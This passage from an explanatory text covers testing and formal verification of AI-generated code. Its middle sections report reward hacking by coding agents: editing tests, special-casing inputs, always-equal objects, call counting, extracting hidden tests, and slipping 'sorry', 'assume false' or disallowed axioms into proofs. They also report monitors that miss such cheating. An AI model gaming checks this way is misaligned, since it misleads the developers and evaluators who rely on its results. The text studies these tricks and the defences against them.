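But if somebody asks the model in English for a function that halves a whole number, there is no original to compare with. For -3, the function might return -1 or -2, and either answer fits the request. Before anyone can check the result, somebody has to decide which answer is right and write it down, for instance as a test.

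## What do passing tests show about generated code?

A passing test shows that a program gave the expected result for one input on one run. Before drawing conclusions about other inputs, a tester has to know how closely the tests resemble real use and whether the expected results were right.

Testing every input is seldom possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years, so testers can only try a sample.

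### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is

`(1 - p)^n`

A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. A tester who sees 3,000 straight passes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. More generally, if n tests all pass and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

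Passing tests may be enough for a web page, but software that could bring down an aircraft typically has to fail less than once in 10^9 hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to run the software for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, makes a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure.

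Engineers can sometimes feed in test inputs faster than they would arrive in use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Engineers can also extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

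These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the code will receive in use. Random tests over all integers would expose the faulty replacement of `x / 2` with `x >> 1` almost immediately, but a tester who thought of x as a price and tried only positive values could run a million tests without finding the fault. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by searching for an input that makes the code fail and then sending it.

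The 3/n limit also applies only to a fixed program and to tests that played no part in choosing it. Coding agents usually violate both conditions. If an agent changes the code after 2,000 passes, strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the change may have introduced a new fault. When an agent revises its code until the tests pass, the code passes partly because it was selected to pass. The synthesizer's wrong candidate x + y passed three examples for this reason.

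*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) reports the same problem with AlphaEvolve, the agent behind Google's data-centre heuristic. Bérczi, a mathematician, wanted a function that ranks each stage of a geometric process. If the ranks keep falling, apart from limited delays, the process must end. His evaluator tested each candidate on 71 examples, and AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations. Bérczi then discovered a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on that function. He extended the set to 100 examples, including the ones that had broken the old function, and AlphaEvolve found another function with a perfect score. He presents the general claim as a conjecture, since 100 successes cannot rule out a failure on another example.

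### Who knows the right answer?

A tester can easily generate 3,000 random inputs, but also needs to know whether the 3,000 outputs are right. The method for deciding this is called a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a good one is called the oracle problem. Sorting a list of names is an easy case because a short program can check that the output is in order and contains the same names as the input. For a program that calculates income tax, working out the right answers may take as much effort as writing the program. In such cases, testers often use weaker checks, such as whether the program crashes.

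Another common solution is to have whoever wrote the code also write the expected results. Suppose a shop asks an agent to make delivery free for "orders over $50". The agent writes the condition `total > 50`, along with a test that an order of exactly $50 is still charged for delivery. The test passes. But the shop has been advertising free delivery from $50, so both the code and the test are wrong. More tests from the same agent would probably repeat the mistake, because they would be based on the same reading of the request. Such tests are still useful for catching a slip such as `total < 50`, or a later change that breaks the rule, but they cannot catch a misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests.

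One remedy is to have somebody else write a second program and compare the two. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, run them on the same input, and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Some engineers also proposed using agreement as a test oracle, by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

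### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and report 240 intermediate results. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. A program counted as finished only after it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program.

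Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They checked the outputs against a 28th program, taken from an earlier project, which had already been through several million test cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

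About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students calculated the angle the points form and checked whether it was zero, forgetting that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the results. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of the common mistakes.

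The experiment used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson also counted every input on which several programs failed, even when their wrong answers differed, so comparing the outputs would still have exposed some of these failures. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. A second version can still be useful, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise, but agreement between versions is weaker evidence than multiplying their small failure probabilities suggests.

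N-version programming used to be too expensive for most projects, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. But models may be less independent than students. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This study tested question answering rather than programming, so the figure does not carry over directly to code, but it gives little reason to assume independence.

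### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Many published claims about coding agents rely on tests that people wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A developer had already fixed each problem and added tests for the fix. A model gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, but not the developer's tests. Its patch (a set of changes to the code) counts as a success if it passes those tests and breaks none of the old ones.

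In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asks that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code should read type hints. The developer's solution included a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by name. The description never mentions the name, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails.
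- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The percentage applies to problems that a model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more.

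These tests reject correct code and so make a model look worse than it is. Tests can also accept faulty code, which is more dangerous in everyday work because a developer will probably investigate a failure but has no reason to investigate a pass. OpenAI's first audit could reveal little about tests that are too easy, since these produce passes and the audit covered only problems that o3 kept failing.

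OpenAI's next audit did look for weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement five months earlier. In eight months, the best models' score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Although both groups were looking for weak tests, they disagreed about how common they were. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

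*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that were too narrow. The whole range is below OpenAI's figures, but it covers fewer kinds of fault.

A flawed test can make a high score misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro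 from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A copied patch may be good code, but passing the test with it does not show that the model could have written it.

### What the maintainers would accept

Open-source maintainers ask for more than passing tests before they add a patch to their project. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

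Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers as judges than with the automatic tests.

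Some patches passed the tests but failed to solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is a reason to ask for changes but does not make the code incorrect. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because they could not respond to criticism, as human contributors normally do. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. METR suspects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

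### Code that beats the tests

The maintainers were mostly judging honest attempts. Reward hacking is a more serious problem for tests, because the program raises its score without doing the task. A simple way to pass the test `is_prime(7) == False`, which is wrong because 7 is a prime number, is to add this line to an otherwise correct function:

`if x == 7: return False`

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used such wrong tests to measure how often agents cheat. It took tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the description. It did this either by altering one expected value or by keeping the right value and adding a second test requiring a different one for the same input. The instructions were to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify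 the tests. No correct program can pass, so every pass counts as cheating, and the ideal score is 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Passing an altered-value task may have an innocent explanation, since a model might treat the description as out of date and the test as right. That explanation does not work for the contradictory tests, because no ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

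The agents still found ways to pass. Some edited the tests, despite the instruction. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned a special answer, as in the line above. A few returned an object that compares as equal to anything, so that `result == 4` and `result == 5` are both true. Others counted the test's calls to the function and changed the answer on the second call. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

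Reward hacking can occur without any plan to deceive. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that writes CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and claimed that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Outside programmers soon found a fault in the evaluator, which Sakana acknowledged. The evaluator ran a trusted program first, and the correct answer was still in memory when the new kernel started. A kernel could therefore return that answer with almost no calculation and appear both correct and extremely fast. The search favoured such kernels because they scored well.

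Bérczi's first candidates relied on a similar leak. Their input data included a number that grew as the geometric process went on, so a function could use it to produce falling ranks without measuring anything about the geometry. He removed such clues and added a check that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected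 answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, since any exploit METR failed to detect would have counted as an honest success.

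### Defences and their measured effects

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much various precautions reduce cheating:

| Precaution | Effect on cheating | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop and report faulty tests, instead of just asking it to pass them | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on contradictory LiveCodeBench tests | On contradictory SWE-bench tests, stricter wording lowered it only from 66% to 54% |
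| Hiding the tests | Close to zero on SWE-bench | The agent also solves fewer of the normal tasks |
| Letting the agent read the tests but not change them | Prevents edits to the tests | Special answers and false equality still work |
| Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, on contradictory SWE-bench tests | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
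| Allowing one submission instead of up to ten | The average over all models fell from 38% to 33% on contradictory SWE-bench tests | Success on normal SWE-bench tasks fell from 83% to 80% |
| Having another model look for cheating | It detected 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench | It detected only 42–65% on SWE-bench |

Letting the agent ask for human help is probably the easiest measure to adopt, because it barely lowers performance on normal tasks. It may work so well because the other instructions give the agent no honest way to stop the harness from reporting failed tests. Automatic monitors were less encouraging, missing between a third and more than half of the cheating in SWE-bench, whose large projects are closer to real work than short exercises are.

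Hidden tests are the strongest of these defences, provided that they stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits show that an agent may be able to access them through the environment where its code runs. Old versions of a project can also reveal the answers. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company Cursor sealed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access. This account is second-hand, and part of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

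These precautions protect tests from the agent, but they don't improve a test that checks too little. An agent that never cheats can still pass such a test with a faulty program. For instance, an evaluator that measures only one application's latency will accept a scheduler that starves all the others.

### Large programs with strong oracles

Agents have nevertheless built very large programs by working against tests, most successfully where a good oracle already existed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

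Few kinds of software come with better tests than compilers. Compiler developers have collected difficult C programs for decades, and the new compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the collections Anthropic used, including one from GCC. Large open-source programs, such as databases, served as further tests. GCC could also act as the oracle. When the Linux kernel failed to start, the agents at first all ran into the same bug and got in each other's way. The harness then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler compile the rest. If the mixed kernel worked, the files causing the failure were among those GCC had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by moving more files to GCC. Different random choices let each agent work on a different bug.

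The finished compiler still had obvious faults. Its machine code was slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimizations turned off. It could not produce the small piece of 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, so it relied on GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker were unreliable, and towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. The compiler may also have less obvious faults, because fixed test suites tend to miss silent errors in machine code. GCC's developers had used large test suites for many years before Csmith's random programs exposed 79 bugs in GCC.

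Translating an existing program offers an even closer oracle. When Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in July 2026, the Zig version already showed what the Rust version had to do. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so the same tests can run on either version. For any other input, a developer can run both versions and compare the results. This largely removes the need to work out the right answer, but somebody still has to think of the input. Two versions can also print the same output but differ in how much memory they use or in what happens when two operations overlap. If the old version has a bug, the comparison will pass a new version that repeats it and flag one that fixes it.

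## Can generated code be proved correct?

Comparing an old program with a new one covers only the inputs somebody thinks to try. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that the program meets a formal specification for every permitted input. The proof's value depends on the specification, which we assume for now is already written and correct.

### A proof about a short program

Dafny is a programming language in which the specification stands next to the code. This Dafny method returns the largest element of an array of whole numbers:

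```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
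    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element, which any code that calls the method must satisfy. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the method must satisfy in return. One line specifies that no element is larger than m (`forall k` means "for every position k", and `==>` means "implies"), and the other that m is one of the elements.

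The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop starts and after every round. Together they state that m is the largest of the first i elements. For the array 3, 8, 5, m is 3 when i is 1, and 8 when i is 2 or 3. The proof for all arrays has four steps:

1. Before the loop, i is 1 and m is the first element, so m is the largest of the first i elements. The precondition guarantees that a first element exists.
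2. Suppose the invariants hold at the start of a round. If `a[i]` is larger than m, it is also larger than all the earlier elements, and the code makes it the new m. Otherwise m is still at least as large as every element so far. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements, so the invariants hold again once i has increased by one.
3. The loop stops when i equals the length of the array. The first i elements are then the whole array, so m satisfies the postcondition.
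4. The loop does stop, because i grows by one in every round and cannot pass the length.

The argument works for any number of rounds, so it covers arrays of every length.

### Leaving the steps to a solver

Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, the kind of program that synthesizers and Alive2 also use. For the case in step 2 where `a[i]` is not larger than m, Dafny in effect asks the solver for values that make all three of these statements true:

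```
every element before position i is at most m
a[i] is at most m
some element before position i + 1 is greater than m
```

No such values exist. The element in the last statement would have to be either before position i or at it, and the other two statements rule out both. When the solver reports this, Dafny counts the case as proved. The programmer has to write only the specification, the code and the invariants.

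If the programmer deletes the last invariant, Dafny rejects the method, although the code is still correct. After the loop, Dafny can use only what the invariants state about m, and the remaining ones would allow m to be 100 for the array 3, 8, 5. A rejection therefore means Dafny found no proof, and the fault may lie in the code or in the invariants. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that a verifier of this type lists the obligations it could not prove. A coding agent can use that list to revise its work. Verus does the same job for Rust programs.

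### Writing the proof out

In Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. One step in a proof about the largest element might be that x is at most `max x y`, which is the theorem `le_max_left` in Lean's library. If a model cites `le_max_right` instead, which is about y, Lean rejects the step.

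Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use the problem of finding the largest element of a list to show how much a program's form affects its proof. A recursive version takes the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern, one element at a time. Another version, like the Dafny loop, goes through the list once and keeps the largest value so far. It is shorter but harder to prove. The value it holds may change after one step, so the proof needs a more general statement that covers every possible starting value. Nothing in the specification suggests that statement, so the prover has to invent it, much as the Dafny programmer has to invent the invariant.

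Models often write a program first, which then turns out to be hard to prove correct. Li and colleagues had agents plan the program and the proof together. Across four models and three benchmarks, these agents solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two ordinary methods.

### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. In *Prediction* (2025), he argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. So nobody needs to know how the model found the proof or how often it fails. Proof-carrying code rests on the same idea.

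Proofs also rule out some of the tricks that agents use to pass tests. A line such as `if x == 7: return False` can pass a test of the number 7, but it can't help prove that the function is correct for all numbers. An agent can still try to change what the checker checks. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning. Dafny accepts whatever comes after `assume false;`, because anything follows from a false statement.

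Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, found both tricks when they asked models to write textbook algorithms with proofs. Dafny accepted 55.8% of the solutions by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the share fell to 40.3% after another model screened them. Some of the solutions that model rejected contained such tricks. Others had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, which the specification did not forbid.

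A proof can also pass Lean's checks by relying on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under a benchmark's own rules, but only 89 when proofs that used disallowed axioms were excluded. Using a disallowed axiom is not necessarily cheating. For example, Lean's command `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code, and it adds an axiom to record that the proof also depends on Lean's compiler.

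Evaluators can block these routes with simple checks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used by Rust-Prover, a tool from the software company Asymptotic. Rust-Prover requires the theorem to match the original byte for byte, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

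The kernel could still have a bug, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted may be more likely to exploit one than an honest developer is. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recommends in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that people write several independent versions of the kernel and compare their results. This is feasible because a kernel has only a few thousand lines of code.

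### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base of a proof about a program extends well beyond the checker:

| Part of the trusted base | What it includes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | The kernel; for Dafny and Verus, the solver and the code that writes its formulas | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Language semantics | The formal description of what each statement in the language does | The description differs from the real language |
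| Compiler | The translation into machine code | The compiler changes the program's meaning, a risk that CompCert's proof greatly reduces for C |
| Hardware | The processor and memory | A fault changes a value while the program runs |
| Stated assumptions | Preconditions, axioms and descriptions of outside libraries | Another program calls the method with an empty array |

Binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, shows how the semantics can matter. It computes a midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. Suppose somebody proves the program correct for integers of unlimited size, then runs it with signed 32-bit integers. If `low` and `high` are both about 1.5 billion, the program fails despite the valid proof, because their sum is about 3 billion and the largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647.

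Rust-Prover avoids this mistake because its Lean version of a Rust program treats every overflow as a failure, and the theorem rules failures out. But the kernel checks only the Lean version, not whether it matches the Rust code, so the translator is part of the trusted base too. Serbanuta and colleagues tested the translation by running Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results matched the Rust programs every time. They also had to rewrite the code or specification of 27 problems before translating them, and relied on tests, arguments and reviews to show that the meaning had stayed the same.

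Outsiders also usually have to trust a solver's answer, whereas anyone can recheck a Lean proof with a different kernel. De Moura adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He and the Rust-Prover team have a stake in Lean, but the work on Alive2 showed that solvers do have bugs.

### What proofs used to cost

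Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers proved correct in Isabelle. According to Kleppmann, it had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs. He argues that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs.

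### What models can prove now

Researchers have measured how much of this work models can take over. In most of their tests, the model receives a formal specification and must write both the code and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tests models on Verina, a set of small Lean tasks, and on a larger selection from the vericoding benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tests them on CLEVER, which adapts a popular set of short programming exercises. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in four widely used languages. For VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues also supplied the code, so the model wrote only the proofs.

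| Benchmark | Tasks | Best success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 single functions in Lean | 96.3% (GPT-5.4) | Yao, May 2026 |
| Vericoding benchmark | 423 Lean tasks out of more than 12,000 in three languages; includes Verina | 95.0% (GPT-5.4) | Yao, May 2026 |
| CLEVER | 161 single functions in Lean | 92.3% of those with a sound specification | Sosso and colleagues, May 2026 |
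| AlgoVeri | 77 textbook algorithms | 42.9% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, 14.3% in Lean (different models) | Zhao and colleagues, February 2026 |
| VeriCodeBench | 100 functions in each of four languages | 87% in C, 96% in Java, 98% in Rust, 95% in Python (Claude Sonnet 5, no repairs) | Qian and colleagues, September 2026 |
| VeriContest | 1,007 competition problems in Rust | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 |

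Feedback from the checker accounts for much of this success. On Verina, GPT-5.4 solved 21.7% of the tasks within five attempts, with reasoning off and no way to search Lean's library. With reasoning, search and a continuous record of its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 96.3% within fifty. On a harder set of 62 tasks about very large numbers, it solved 20 within twenty calls, 42 within thirty and 54 within fifty. A benchmark that allows only a few attempts can therefore greatly underestimate what an agent can prove.

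The AlgoVeri results are lower partly for that reason and partly because most of the models came out in 2025. The tasks are also harder. A red-black tree, for instance, keeps sorted data balanced so that searches stay fast. It's fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the data in order, but a proof about inserting an item has to show that the whole tree stays balanced.

CLEVER's full task also requires the model to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. The best result in the original study was one success in 161 problems, while the agents Sosso and colleagues tested solved up to 59. The agents were unlikely to solve all 161, because the audit found apparent errors in 80 of the references, and CLEVER's developers accepted those findings.

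Results on VeriContest have changed the fastest. When its developers published it in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95% of the problems in Verus on its first attempt. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about the problems in Lean, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 could revise its proofs up to 40 times and used a different verifier. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave it the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with ten attempts at each. It solved 49, 18 of them on the first attempt. Some of the reference proofs may have been in its training data, because they were already public.

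One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program takes digits off the end of one variable, `cur`, and adds them to the end of another, `res`. For 123, the two variables go through these values:

| cur | res |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

Opus 5.5 found an invariant: in every row, moving the remaining digits of `cur` onto `res` gives the same final answer, here 321. The model wrote about 150 lines of Lean and finished the proof in about two minutes, after three checks.

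Smaller models have improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. A company reported these results for its own tool, but the proofs are easy to check. It isn't yet clear how well the method works outside competitions. Rust-Prover's developers have used it on code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026, and they say they don't yet know how much of their success will carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

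### From single functions to whole programs

Real programs have many parts, and a proof about one part may rely on facts about several others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software such as blockchain protocols, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. The projects contain 2,705 specifications in total. A typical one, for a bank's ledger, requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero.

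The best agent proved everything in 27 of the 43 projects, but nothing in the hardest ones. In ten projects, every agent failed, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code. The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of first proving general facts that many proofs could use. They could also write their own code, which helped when a simpler program met the same specifications. In harder projects, though, their rewrites often broke proofs elsewhere. The tests date from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

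Specifications also grow, from 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of small programs, to 117 in SWE-Proof, another collection that *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses.

The compression library zlib is a more substantial piece of real software, and countless programs use it. De Moura reports that his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert it from C to Lean with very little guidance. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original:

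`decompress(compress(data, level)) = data`

The theorem covers every compression level and all data smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). Claude had capped the number of steps the program could take, and needed the size limit to show that the program would never run out of them. The size limit has nothing to do with zlib, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

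This is an impressive result for a model with no special training in proofs, but the theorem covers the Lean version, not the C library that people use. De Moura takes the tests to confirm that the two behave alike, though tests only sample their behaviour. The theorem would also hold for a program that left the data uncompressed. De Moura points out that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system because it does one thing at a time and has a clear written standard.

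*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) applies a similar approach to whole applications. Agents convert the applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and check them against the originals, and other agents then try to make them faster. The paper also uses the single functions in Verina, which are already in Lean. For each function, the task is to write a faster version and prove that it gives the same result as the old one on every valid input. As in superoptimization, the old function serves as the specification.

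### Will proofs become routine?

Kleppmann predicts that developers will verify far more software as models make proofs much cheaper. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he thinks developers could eventually ignore the generated code, as they now ignore machine code. He wrote this in December 2025, when experts still had to guide the models. Results since then support his forecast for small programs.

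De Moura wants to go further and rebuild the software that other software depends on, with proofs for each part. The work would start with cryptography and basic libraries and also cover databases and compilers. He also argues that the company that sells the AI should not control the verifier. Ammann (2026), in a thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, wants to extend mathematical modelling and formal verification beyond software to science, engineering and decision making. There is much less evidence that this would work than there is for proofs about small functions.

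Engineers have good reasons for doubt. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, gave a talk on AI and verification in May 2026 and published the questions his audience had sent in as *Questions and answers on AI and verification*. One person asked how safety-critical software could stay safe in operation after it had been verified. Another asked how verification could account for timing, power consumption and heat.

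A proof about one competition problem costs a dollar, but the failures in Vero suggest that the cost of verifying a large system is not simply the sum of the costs of verifying its functions. Writing the specifications also costs money, and for most websites an occasional bug may still be cheaper than verification.

Programs that do several things at once are harder to prove correct because their steps can happen in so many orders. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in more than five trillion. This also makes testing harder, and here proofs have an advantage. For example, if the formal description of Amazon's system had allowed for delays of any length, an attempt to prove that its Enactors could never replace a new plan with an old one would have failed, without anyone having to reproduce the delay that led to the outage. De Moura mentions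 Veil, a tool built on Lean that has proved properties of Rabia, a protocol by which any number of machines can agree on a result. Veil's proofs cover a protocol's design, and the code that implements it needs a separate proof.

Requirements also change, and proofs have to change with them. Suppose a customer wants the method `Largest` to accept empty arrays. Without the precondition, `a[0]` is invalid for an empty array, and no result can satisfy the postcondition because there is no element for m to equal. Somebody has to decide what the method should return, and then revise the specification, the code, the invariants and possibly the proofs of every program that calls it. Models weaken this objection because they can redo many of the proofs, but they can't decide what the customer wants.

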